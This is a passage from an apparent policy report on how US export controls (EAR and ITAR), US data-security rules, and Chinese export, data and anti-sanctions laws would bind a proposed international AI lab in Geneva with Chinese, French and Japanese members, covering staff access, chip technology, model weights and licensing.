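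Only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency matters, so a researcher who was born in Wuhan and became a Canadian citizen last year counts as Canadian. A French citizen who later took permanent residency in China would count as Chinese. The arms-export rules are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they take account of every citizenship a person holds or has held.

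US citizens are not foreign persons, so the rule does not apply to them. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*, which uses an older wording of the regulation, also lists US permanent residents and "protected individuals" under immigration law, such as refugees, as exempt. A Chinese citizen with an American green card may therefore see any controlled technology that an American colleague may see. People in these two groups lose the exemption if they lose that status, and someone who moves to Geneva permanently can lose a green card.

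### Using a machine and learning how to build it

An engineer who runs a job on an H100 learns the result of the job but not how Nvidia designed the chip. Running the job reveals no technology or source code, so it is not a release. BIS made the same distinction in its older opinions on cloud computing. Lab employees who only run programs are in the same position as remote users.

Engineers' legal position changes when their work requires a closer understanding of the hardware. To get the most out of a large training run, they may want to know how the processor moves data internally, or may ask the manufacturer why a batch of chips keeps failing. The processor's programming guide is outside the EAR because it is published, but a confidential description of its internal design may be controlled technology. One technical file can contain both kinds of material, so the lab should ask its suppliers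 to classify each document before sending it.

### Whether the chip controls apply to staff

The control list has entries for the technology behind advanced chips and the computers that contain them, mainly 3E001 and 4E001. Sending that technology to China requires a licence. The law treats showing it to a Chinese employee as an export to China, so one might expect that to require a licence too.

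BIS has excluded that case. *Regional stability*, the section of the eCFR (the US government's online text of its regulations) that imposes these licence requirements, states that they "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports". So a Chinese employee in Virginia or Geneva may read documents about advanced chips that the lab could not email to Shanghai without a licence.

The exclusion looks deliberate. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS invited comments in October 2023 on how its chip controls should apply to deemed exports, and the exclusion was still in the regulations in June 2026. BIS then rewrote the neighbouring paragraph in November. Its summary of the November rule mentions no change to the exclusion, but the lab's lawyers should check the amended text because much of the staffing plan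 depends on the exclusion.

The exclusion cancels only the requirements in its own paragraph, and the same design file may fall under another entry. Entry 3E002, for example, controls know-how for certain high-performance processor cores on national-security grounds, and a Chinese employee may need a licence to see that know-how.

Since September 2024, BIS has also separately controlled technology for gate-all-around transistors. The electrode that switches the current in these transistors surrounds the channel on every side, which allows smaller and more efficient chips. Most foreign employees may receive this technology without a licence, but people whose latest citizenship or permanent residency is in China or another country in groups D:1 or D:5 may not. To avoid disrupting existing research, BIS made allowances for people already in their jobs on 6 September 2024 and issued a general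 licence with annual reporting, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes. A new lab would have no staff from before that date, so if it designed its own accelerator with these transistors, it should expect to need licences for Chinese members of the design team. The control covers development and production, so it would not affect engineers who only use finished chips.

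Finally, the exclusion covers only the release to a person. If the engineer takes the same document home to Shanghai on a laptop, the trip is an ordinary reexport to China and requires a licence. Scientists on secondment are a harder case, because if they are reading the document on behalf of an institute in Beijing, BIS could argue that the institute is the real recipient.

### Employees outside the United States

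An employer abroad has another way to avoid needing a licence where one would otherwise be required, as it might be for processor-core technology. Under § 734.20 of the EAR, some releases to staff outside the United States do not count as deemed reexports. The employer must have the right to hold the technology, and the recipient must normally be a "permanent and regular employee", meaning someone whose job lasts at least a year or who works full-time and exclusively for the employer, under its direction, on a long-term contract.

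French and Japanese staff can easily meet these conditions. France, Japan and Switzerland are all in Country Group A:5, a list of close American partners. A permanent employee who is a national only of A:5 countries may receive the technology anywhere within that group.

For a Chinese employee, the lab must also keep the release within Switzerland or another country where it operates, and have effective procedures against diversion. A lab in Geneva must then have either a security clearance for the employee from the Swiss government or a screening programme whose records BIS may inspect. The screening covers "substantive contacts" with D:5 countries, including regular travel to one, a home in one or a salary from one. Nationality alone does not bar anyone, but an employee with such contacts is presumed to pose a risk of diversion unless BIS decides otherwise.

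That presumption would cover many Chinese scientists who visit their families every year, and certainly a secondee whose university in Beijing still pays their salary. The lab would do better to hire Chinese researchers directly on long contracts than to borrow them from member institutions, although family ties and travel would remain an issue.

### How the law treats each kind of knowledge

Much of an AI lab's know-how is not on the Commerce Control List. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99 and can usually go to China without a licence, unless the recipient or the intended use triggers a requirement.

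| What the lab holds | Position in December 2026 | Showing it to a Chinese employee in Geneva | Sending it to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design technology for advanced chips and servers | On the control list | No licence under the main advanced-chip rules; possibly one under the processor-core or gate-all-around controls | Licence needed |
| Unpublished training code | Normally EAR99 | Normally no licence | Normally no licence |
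| Unpublished training methods | Normally EAR99, if subject to the EAR at all | Normally no licence | Normally no licence |
| Secret model weights | No entry since 19 November 2026 | No licence based on the list | No licence based on the list, though other controls may apply |
| Published papers, code and weights | Generally not subject to the EAR | No licence | No licence |

This order has little to do with how valuable the knowledge is. An unpublished method that halves the cost of training could matter more to a rival than the service manual for a three-year-old server, but the manual is more likely to be on the list. BIS built its AI controls around hardware, which officials can count and classify. It tried once to list trained model weights, but that control lasted less than two years and never took practical effect.

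### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created entry 4E091, which covered the weights of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. The Geneva lab's 20,000 H100-class chips, running at half their peak speed, would perform that many operations in just under four months.

The entry did not cover models whose weights were public. It also left out closed models that needed less training than the best open model of equal performance, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that if a developer trained an open model further and kept the result secret, the new weights came under control if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. If the lab took an open model trained with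 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and added 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about six and a half weeks on its machines, the new version would have stayed outside the control because the extra training was less than 25% of the total.

Weights that met the definition needed a licence for every destination. BIS would have presumed approval for a short list of allied countries and denial everywhere else, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* describes a companion rule that extended the control to weights trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology or equipment. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned cloud companies to be suspicious when certain foreign customers wanted help training such a model.

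These provisions would have been a serious obstacle for the example lab. Weights trained in Geneva would have been subject to the EAR because of the chips used to train them. The lab would have needed a licence to send them to Paris, which BIS expected to grant, and another to send them to Beijing, which BIS expected to refuse. Permanent employees could see the weights without a licence only if their employer had its headquarters in one of the listed allied countries. Switzerland was not on that list, so the lab might have needed a licence to let its Chinese researchers examine a model they had helped to train.

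None of this was enforced. GAO, Congress's auditor, reports that the rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but that companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Just before that deadline, the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS said a replacement would follow.

The weights control, a worldwide licence requirement, nevertheless stayed in the printed regulations for another eighteen months, although officials had orders to ignore it. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed the control, entry 4E091. The companion rule for weights trained abroad applied only to weights in that entry, so it no longer covers anything.

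### What can still restrict weights

Since November, where a model is trained has mattered more. Weights on a server in Virginia are subject to the EAR, because everything in the United States is. Weights that the lab trains in Geneva with its own code are foreign-made, and without the companion rule they are probably outside the EAR. If the lab started from an American company's secret model, BIS would have a stronger claim to jurisdiction. MacAskill's plan would put half of the computing power in the United States, which would make it hard to keep the project's weights outside American jurisdiction.

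BIS can still require a licence for weights subject to the EAR because of who will receive them. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that can be supplied with some or all items, often including EAR99 items, only under a licence. The list includes a number of Chinese universities and research institutes. The lab would have to check each Chinese member institution against it before sharing a model supplied by an American partner.

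Licence requirements can also depend on intended use. When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it issued what WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* calls "nonregulatory guidance", which could still trigger licence requirements. The law-firm alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* summarises one of these documents, which covers chips and other goods used to train AI models. An exporter may need a licence if it knows that the model will support weapons of mass destruction or a military-intelligence body.

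BIS can also act through individual orders. The EAR allow it to notify a person that foreign-made items are subject to the regulations under one of the foreign direct product rules and require a licence. An official may give this notice orally but must follow it in writing within two working days. The lab could dispute whether its weights fit any of those rules, but its work would be on hold in the meantime. Commerce does not need an active entry on the list to stop access to a model. Its June 2026 order to Anthropic came while enforcement of the weights control was suspended.

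BIS may find it simpler to license the lab's hardware on condition that the lab obtains consent before sending weights to China, much as it attaches conditions to licences for H200s sold to Chinese data centres. The condition would bind the lab even if the EAR did not cover the weights, since breaking it would put the hardware licence at risk.

### What Americans at the lab may support

BIS limits the support that US persons may give to weapons programmes and military intelligence, and these limits apply to the individual rather than the item. "Support" includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist one of these uses, so salaried research can qualify.

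An American engineer in Geneva might therefore need a licence to help adapt a model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency, even if the lab trained the model in Switzerland and the engineer handled no American technology. The engineer would not need one for ordinary research with Chinese colleagues. If a member government described a project's civilian purpose but did not disclose what its armed forces would do with the results, American staff would have to decide how much they knew, at their own legal risk.

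Green-card holders also count as US persons under these limits. A Chinese citizen with a green card may read controlled technology that other Chinese colleagues may not, but must refuse work that American law allows those colleagues to do.

### A lab that publishes and a lab that keeps secrets

Information leaves the EAR's scope once someone publishes it, which means making it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting it on an open website or presenting it at a conference open to the interested public is enough. Sending a manuscript to co-authors or journal editors also counts if the aim is to publish it. Some encryption software and files for making firearms stay controlled even after publication.

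The exclusion for fundamental research can apply before anything is published. It covers technology and software that arise during research in science, engineering or mathematics, provided the researchers intend to publish the results and are free to do so. Draft papers, failed experiments and whiteboard conversations can qualify.

Suppose first that the Geneva lab publishes all its papers, code and weights. Chinese staff could then take part in the research without deemed-export licences for the results, and Chinese institutions could download them like anyone else. But the exclusion does not cover what the research uses. A confidential chip manual remains controlled technology even when a manufacturer lends it to a scientist for an open project, and the remote-access rule still applies to the project's computing time.

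An open lab could lose the exclusion through its own safety rules. BIS allows some reviews before publication without loss of the exclusion: a brief check for patent rights, a sponsor's check for its own confidential information, the internal reviews of US federal laboratories, and US government review that researchers submit to voluntarily. The list does not include review by a council of member governments that could block a dangerous paper. If the founders gave a council this power, researchers would no longer be free to publish, and their unpublished work would not qualify for the exclusion until the council cleared it.

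If the lab keeps its weights and best training methods secret, which is much closer to what the proposals for a joint lab intend, neither exclusion covers them. Whether the lab needs a licence to share them then depends on jurisdiction, the control list, the recipient and the use. If it publishes a paper about a model but withholds the weights, only the paper is excluded from the controls.

The secret lab is currently not much worse off than the open one, because its methods and weights are generally not on the control list. The difference would become important if BIS listed weights again. The open lab's models would probably stay exempt, as they were under entry 4E091, but the secret lab's Chinese members could need permission to receive a model they had already paid for. The secret lab's founders should not assume that its methods and weights will stay off the list.

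### Training data about Americans

Some training data falls under a different law. The Justice Department's data-security rule, which took effect in April 2025, restricts access by China and several other countries to bulk sensitive data about Americans. As issued, it covers the genomes of more than 100 people, the health or financial records of more than 10,000, and linked personal identifiers for more than 100,000. It applies even if the data is anonymised.

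The rule forbids US persons to sell or license such data to "covered persons". They may give a covered person access through a job or a supply contract only if they meet federal security requirements, and even then they may not give access to bulk genomic data.

Whether someone is a covered person depends mainly on where they live and whom they work for, so a Chinese passport alone is not enough. A Chinese citizen who lives in Geneva and works only for the lab would normally not be covered. A researcher in Shanghai would be covered, and so would a secondee in Geneva who remained an employee of a Chinese university or ministry. The lab itself would be covered if Chinese entities owned at least half of it, which is unlikely with four member governments.

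If an American hospital group licensed 50,000 patient records to the lab, its contract would have to bar the lab from passing them on to covered persons. The lab could train a medical model on the records but would have to keep them from its secondees and from users in China. Most text from the open web raises no such problem, because the rule excludes personal data lawfully available in widely distributed media.

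### A Chinese engineer in Geneva

For example, an engineer who is a citizen only of China, lives in Geneva and has a permanent contract with the lab may have to find out why a training run keeps failing.

Running tests on the accelerators releases no technology. Reading the training code is also usually unproblematic. The lab wrote much of it in Geneva, and some of the rest is open source. Another part is private code from an American partner. Reading that part is a deemed reexport to China, but the code is EAR99 and needs no licence.

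The tests suggest a hardware fault, and the engineer asks for the manufacturer's confidential chip documentation. Because the remote-access rule also covers chip technology, the lab needs a licence to receive the documents. The exclusion for staff then lets the engineer read ordinary advanced-chip technology. But that exclusion belongs to a different part of the EAR, so the lab should ask BIS for a licence that covers both delivery to Geneva and releases to employees. If the documents describe the design of the processor core, the lab may need another licence, or may have to show that the engineer has no substantive contacts with China.

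With the fault repaired, the engineer copies the finished weights to a portable drive for testing in another building in Geneva. That requires no American licence, because the weights are not on the control list and neither the country nor the user has changed.

If the engineer then flies to Shanghai with the documents and the drive, taking the documents is a reexport of listed technology and needs a licence. The weights on the drive, which took the whole machine nearly four months to produce, need a licence only if the recipient, the intended use or a BIS order triggers a requirement. The lab would have to rely on the engineer's employment contract or a condition in its hardware licence to keep the weights in Geneva.

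## When the lab's work falls under arms-export law

Ordinary AI chips and general-purpose models do not fall under the ITAR, the US arms-export rules. Any US export controls on them come from the Commerce Department under the EAR. Commerce also issued the June 2026 order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, compares the order to the letters BIS uses to impose licence requirements on individual exporters.

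An item's intended use after export does not by itself decide whether the ITAR apply, according to *Purpose and Definitions*, the opening part of the ITAR in the Code of Federal Regulations. If a Chinese military laboratory ordered an H100, the chip would still be an EAR item, although BIS would almost certainly refuse the licence.

The State Department may, with the Defense Department's agreement, add any item that provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage" to the Munitions List. If it added the most capable models, the lab's main product would come under arms-export law.

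### What would bring the lab under the ITAR

The lab's work most obviously falls under arms-export law when it involves something already on the Munitions List. eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* includes firearms specially designed for automatic tracking or firing, and guidance systems specially designed for missiles. Each category also covers services and technical data directly related to its weapons, and technical data includes software.

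If the Geneva lab trains a model to recognise vehicles in photographs, the model is general-purpose software and stays outside the ITAR. If a member government then has the lab adapt it to guide a missile to its target, the adapted version probably belongs on the US Munitions List. The ITAR exclude software developed for general use, or for both military and civilian products, but only if documents written during development, not afterwards, show that this was the aim.

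Military funding is a sign that the lab's work may fall under arms-export law. The law firm Hinckley Allen (2023) treats the results of any AI research that the Pentagon funds for military purposes as covered by the U.S. Munitions List. At least some of the list's entries are narrower than that. The entry for developmental guns, for example, excludes projects that the funding contract identifies as both civil and military.

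Training data can also bring a project under the ITAR. Technical data means information required to design, build, operate, repair or modify a defence article. It does not include published information or the general science that universities teach. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that a dataset in any file format may qualify as technical data if it reflects the performance specifications of listed weapons, contains targeting parameters or includes results from simulations of controlled missions.

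Technical data stays controlled under the ITAR when it is mixed into a larger collection, because it counts as a defence article, and a defence article stays controlled when someone builds it into an unlisted product. Ten missile drawings among ten million web pages are therefore still controlled. It is unsettled whether the weights of a model trained on the drawings also "incorporate" them. A cautious lawyer would assume they do if the model can reproduce the drawings' contents.

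The lab can also come under the ITAR through what its American staff do for their colleagues. A defence service covers not only teaching foreigners to design a defence article but also helping them to test, repair or use one. Three features of the definition could catch out AI researchers:

- The weapon does not have to be American. Helping a French team with a French missile counts.
- The information does not have to be secret. Section 124.1 of the ITAR requires approval even if everything the American uses is in the public domain.
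- Nobody has to be paid, and one occasion is enough.

Testing a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities is not in itself a defence service, because the model is not a weapon, but marking its answers can be. If the model proposes a missile-guidance design and an American expert tells foreign colleagues which part would fail and why, the expert has helped them design a missile.

### When a model generates controlled data on request

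Even if nobody has put a controlled document into the system, a model trained on public physics and engineering could combine what it has learned into a working design. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that today's leading models can probably generate information controlled under the ITAR or the EAR. A foreign adversary might be able to obtain guidance code or radar schematics through an ordinary web interface, without needing the model's weights.

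The same article argues that export law suits this case badly, because legislators and officials designed it for discrete transfers. In an ordinary export, a company knows what a drawing shows and who wants it, so it can classify the drawing, name the recipient in a licence application and wait for a decision. A model produces the document only when a user asks for it. The operator may not know who the user is, and would need a weapons engineer to tell whether the answer is controlled, wrong or copied from a textbook. The operator also cannot apply for a licence in the second or two before the answer appears.

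Part of this argument is weaker for a joint lab than for a public chatbot, because the Geneva lab would know its users' names, nationalities and employers and could record every request. It still would not know in advance what a model would generate, and therefore what the lab would be exporting.

Jurisdiction is also uncertain. If a Chinese scientist in Geneva queries a model on a server in Virginia and receives controlled technical data, the data has left the United States, which is an ordinary export. The case for American jurisdiction is weaker if the answer comes from a model that the lab trained and runs in Geneva without American technical data. Even then, American colleagues who helped turn the answer into a weapon would be providing a defence service.

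### Why China's membership makes approval so difficult

BIS reviews many of the lab's EAR applications case by case, but the ITAR is much stricter on China, which falls under the policy of refusal in § 126.1. FindLaw's January 2025 copy of the section lists China among eight countries with no exceptions. Russia is on a second list, of countries with exceptions, and may still receive case-by-case approval for government space cooperation. The U.S. State Department updated the section's entries for seven countries in 2025, but not China's.

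The policy for China rests on statute as well as regulation. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, President George H. W. Bush suspended arms exports to China. Congress wrote the suspension into law in February 1990, in section 902 of the Foreign Relations Authorization Act. A president can lift it by reporting to Congress either that China has carried out a list of political reforms or that lifting it is in the national interest. Bush and Bill Clinton used the national-interest waiver to let China launch American-made satellites.

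A waiver for the lab is therefore legally possible without a vote in Congress, but it would remove only the statutory obstacle. The State Department would still have to depart from its own policy and approve each transfer. The satellite waivers also covered specific projects with known hardware, whereas a research lab cannot predict everything its staff will need to share.

Without prior approval, nobody may make a proposal to China, or to anyone acting for it, that is detailed enough for the recipient to decide whether to acquire a defence article or enter an agreement. An American company could therefore break the law just by presenting a plan for joint work on missile-warning software to the lab's Chinese council member, before any work began. Anyone who knows of such a proposal must inform the State Department immediately.

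The ITAR count a person's former citizenships as well as current citizenships and permanent residencies. The Wuhan-born researcher who is only Canadian under the EAR is therefore both Canadian and Chinese under the ITAR, even though China does not recognise dual nationality and the researcher will normally have lost Chinese citizenship. In 2022 the State Department proposed to count only current citizenships and permanent residencies. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*, the department had concluded from experience that a former status should not automatically count. The regulations still counted former citizenships in September 2026.

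An exemption in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* covers employees of foreign organisations that the State Department has already approved as recipients. Regular employees who are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Japan, Switzerland, Australia or New Zealand can receive unclassified data fairly easily. Others need a host-country security clearance or a screening for "substantive contacts", much as under the EAR. These contacts include "recent or continuing contact" with nationals of countries covered by § 126.1. On a literal reading, an Indian engineer who shares an office with a Chinese colleague would be presumed to pose a risk of diversion.

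The ITAR's exclusion for fundamental research covers only work at accredited universities and colleges in the United States. Unpublished work in Geneva does not qualify, even if the researchers are free to publish it.

### How a technical assistance agreement works

For members other than China, the usual form of permission is a technical assistance agreement (TAA), a contract under which an American party may share controlled knowledge with named foreign parties. An American radar company would usually need one, for example, to help the lab's French and Japanese staff adapt a model to military radar data. The U.S. State Department's *Guidelines for Preparing Agreements* (2022) explains how to draft a TAA, and its *ITAR Part 124* lists what the agreement must contain.

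1. **Registration.** The company registers with the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. It has to be the applicant, because a foreign organisation such as the lab can receive approval only for later reexports and retransfers.
2. **Drafting.** The agreement describes the technical data and the help the company will give, names the parties and countries, and sets an end date. It must include standard clauses, one of which forbids the foreign parties to pass the data on without permission. A letter of transmittal adds details such as the estimated value.
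3. **Review.** The State Department consults the Defense Department and any other agency concerned. It can approve the agreement, approve it with conditions, return it or refuse it. Some agreements, such as those of very high value, also have to go to Congress.
4. **Signature.** Once the department has approved the agreement, the parties sign it and put any conditions into effect. The company files a signed copy within 30 days of its entry into force.
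5. **Amendment.** If the parties want to add a Swiss institute, share another kind of data or extend the end date, they need approval before the change takes effect. For minor administrative changes, such as a new delivery schedule, the company only has to file a copy afterwards.

The department may suspend or revoke its approval without notice. The company can ask the department to reconsider, but the ITAR exclude these decisions from court review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on challenging federal agencies. While the agreement is in force, the lab must keep its Chinese staff out of the project's meetings, files and machines.

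A large project can need many of these agreements. NASA built the James Webb Space Telescope with the European and Canadian space agencies, and by January 2009 the project had more than 130 agreements planned or approved. One reason is that a government-to-government agreement does not replace a contractor's own TAA, as NASA (2013) reminded its staff. A treaty founding the Geneva lab would not replace TAAs either, unless it changed American law.

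The paperwork also affected how people worked. In a staff briefing, NASA (2004) told the telescope's team to be careful in teleconferences with foreign partners and to exchange only what they needed to. It mentioned that Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Hughes and Loral had paid fines for ITAR violations involving China. Webb's partners were all friendly to the United States, but TAAs caused friction even with Europeans on other space projects. In 2017, late in construction, the government moved the telescope by name from the Munitions List to the Commerce list.

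### Keeping the lab's work outside the ITAR

With China as a member, the lab's best course is to avoid ITAR-controlled work altogether. Exemptions for close allies would not help its Chinese staff. It could screen its work in five steps:

1. **Record the purpose of each project before it starts.** The record should give the funder, the intended users and the civilian applications. It is also the evidence the lab would need to show that its software is general-purpose.
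2. **Compare the project with the Munitions List.** If the answer is unclear, the lab can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination, a formal ruling on whether an item is on the list. It should receive a preliminary response within ten working days and may ask for faster handling after 45 days without a final one. Chinese staff should stay off the project in the meantime.
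3. **Check data before training.** Suppliers should state where their data came from. The lab should search for export-control markings, defence contractors' drawings and military simulation results, and remove them.
4. **Set limits on help from Americans.** They should not assist foreign colleagues with any country's weapons, even by explaining published material.
5. **Test the finished model separately.** A team made up only of US persons, working in the United States, can try to obtain weapons data from the model, because sharing technical data among themselves there is not an export. The team can then tell Geneva which subjects to block without sending back the answers.

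The fifth step would exclude Chinese, French and Japanese scientists from detailed tests of whether a model can help design missiles, torpedoes or military radar. They would have to trust an American team's conclusions without seeing the evidence, even though one reason to build a joint lab is that rival governments do not trust each other's assurances. Some tests concerning chemical and biological weapons would raise the same problem, since the Munitions List includes certain warfare agents. Nuclear-weapons design falls mainly under the Atomic Energy Act, which has its own prohibitions. Scientists from all the member countries could still study together whether models deceive their users, resist correction or follow instructions reliably, because that work requires no knowledge of weapons.

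A mistake might come to light when an American supplier finds its own marked drawings in a dataset, or when someone reading the request logs finds that a model has given a user a detailed guidance design. The State Department could also rule that a project is on the Munitions List months after Chinese staff joined it. If the lab has a TAA, American officials may discover a problem through Blue Lantern, their programme for checking how recipients use approved exports.

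The department encourages people to report their own violations, but anyone who knows that controlled data has gone to China must report it at once. Removing what a trained model has learned from a drawing is much harder than deleting the drawing from the dataset. The lab might have to withdraw the model from its Chinese members and train it again without the drawing.

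## Chinese and European laws that bind the lab at the same time

Every founder of the Geneva lab has its own export controls, and so does Switzerland. These laws usually add paperwork and limit the lab's options without contradicting each other. If American law forbids sending an accelerator to Shanghai and Chinese law forbids sending a Shanghai model to Geneva, the lab can obey both by leaving each where it is. Laws conflict when one requires an act that another punishes. The lab cannot avoid such a conflict by being cautious, because refusing to deal with somebody may be the act that the second law punishes.

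Chinese export controls and most European rules only add prohibitions. Conflicts come mainly from China's laws against complying with foreign sanctions and, to a lesser degree, from laws against discrimination by nationality.

### What China restricts on its way to the lab

China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers military, nuclear and dual-use items. It applies to shipments out of the country and to transfers of controlled items from Chinese citizens or organisations to foreign ones. The rule on transfers resembles the American deemed-export rule. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) notice on rare-earth technology, *公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025), counts all Chinese citizens and organisations as exporters, as well as everyone in China. Under it, a Chinese scientist in Geneva could need a Chinese licence to explain magnet-making to a French colleague. China has suspended the notice, but it indicates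 how broadly the ministry interprets the law.

For AI, the more important list is China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export. Nobody may export a prohibited technology. To export a restricted one, the exporter must obtain a letter of intent from the authorities before substantive negotiations with the foreign side, and then a licence after both sides sign the contract. Since 2020 the restricted part has included some recommendation software and speech technology.

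On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export controls, 23 of them in AI. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. The same prohibition would apply to AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The draft would restrict design technology for certain stacked AI chips and, according to a researcher quoted in the newspaper, "important" large models.

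China's draft AI export rules cover installing a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not access to it through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company contributing its best unreleased model might therefore need a licence to copy the weights to Geneva, but not to keep them in Shanghai and let the lab's staff send queries. However, scientists need the weights to retrain a model or examine its internal workings, so queries would serve only part of the lab's purpose.

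The controls would not cover technology that is already public. The draft would also simplify licensing for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad, though the latter provision is unlikely to cover a lab owned by four governments. Consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, reports that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedure by 22 October, so it is evidently possible to complete.

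If the Chinese draft becomes law, a Chinese member may need its government's permission to bring a model to Geneva. The United States, by contrast, has just removed model weights from its export-control list.

Beijing may object even more strongly if a company moves its whole business into the lab. In 2026 China's foreign-investment reviewers blocked the foreign purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

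Research institutions may find China's export controls easier to comply with than companies do. *Understanding China's Export Controls*, a study for the Dutch government by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues, finds that China does not impose blanket rules on universities and research institutes, and has developed flexible tools that keep exchanges open where that suits its policy. This flexibility would favour a lab that Beijing had helped to found, but it depends on the government's continuing goodwill.

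### Data and researchers leaving China

Training data may need separate permission to leave China. Under March 2024 rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, an organisation must pass a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. It must also pass one to send personal information on a million or more people in a year, or sensitive personal information, such as health records, on 10,000 or more. Smaller transfers of personal information generally need a standard contract or a certificate, but non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people needs neither.

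A Shanghai hospital that wanted to contribute 50,000 patient records, as many as the American set in the earlier example, would therefore need an assessment. Even if both sets were lawfully in Geneva, the secondees barred from the American records could not work on the combined data.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official approval. If BIS wants a Chinese user's records to check compliance with a licence, and those records are in Shanghai, the user may need that approval before responding. Decree 834, a set of supply-chain regulations that took effect on 31 March 2026, also limits the gathering of supply-chain information (see the law firm Paul Hastings' note *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction*). The lab can avoid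 much of this trouble by creating its access logs, contracts and user files in Geneva and keeping them there.

Getting researchers out of China may be just as hard. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Neither report describes a published rule, so there is no licence to apply for. The founders could ask China to promise in the founding agreement that the staff it nominates may travel. That promise would matter most if some of the machines were in the United States.

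### Rare earths and Chinese blacklists

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors, fans and disk drives. Since April 2025 exporters have needed case-by-case licences for seven of them. In October 2025 China added five more and, for the first time, claimed control over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The threshold was 0.1% of the product's value, compared with the 25% that American law usually applies to foreign goods with American parts. China was to review licence applications individually if they were connected with the most advanced chips or with AI of potential military use.

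After trade talks with Washington, China suspended the October measures for a year. It has since extended the suspension, but only until 10 January 2027 (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026). The April licensing remains in force (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). If the suspension lapses, a Japanese manufacturer might need a Chinese licence to send the lab a cooling system. A similar suspension covers gallium, germanium and antimony for American buyers until 27 January 2027, but a ban on dual-use exports to American military users remains in place (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

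China also has a counterpart to the American Entity List. In June 2026 it put ten American companies on its export control list and barred anyone in any country from passing them dual-use items of Chinese origin (Xinhua, *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list*, 2026). In February it had placed 40 Japanese organisations on either that list or a watch list (Jiang and Xiong, *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities*, 2026). It has since added 14 entities from the European Union (CMS, *China expands reporting regime for export control*). The lab would have to check its French and Japanese partners against the Chinese lists, just as it checks Chinese institutes against the American one.

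### Chinese penalties for obeying foreign sanctions

Article 12 of China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (NPC Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国反外国制裁法*, 2021) forbids organisations and individuals to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign restrictions on Chinese citizens and organisations. Officials can put those who take part in making or implementing such restrictions on a countermeasures list. They can also extend countermeasures to a listed person's spouse and immediate family, and to organisations that the person helps run.

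Decree 835, in force since 13 April 2026, adds a procedure. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* translates the decree in full.

1. **Identification.** The government department in charge of the rule of law, which is the Ministry of Justice, decides whether a foreign measure is improper. It considers international law, the measure's connection with the country that imposed it, the harm to China or Chinese parties, and any other relevant factor.
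2. **Prohibition.** The department may announce its finding. Nobody may then carry out the measure or help to do so. It can also send a prohibition order to a particular organisation or person.
3. **Countermeasures.** Officials may place foreigners who promote or help to implement the measure on a Malicious Entity List. They can refuse them visas, freeze their assets in China, and forbid Chinese organisations to trade, cooperate or share data with them.
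4. **Lawsuits and penalties.** Injured Chinese parties may sue for compensation in Chinese courts. Anyone who defies an order risks fines and limits on trade, data transfers and travel.

Lawyers disagree about how far-reaching the decree will be. The law firm Reed Smith, in *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, stresses that the open-ended criteria leave officials much discretion, whereas Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering*, read the decree as restrained.

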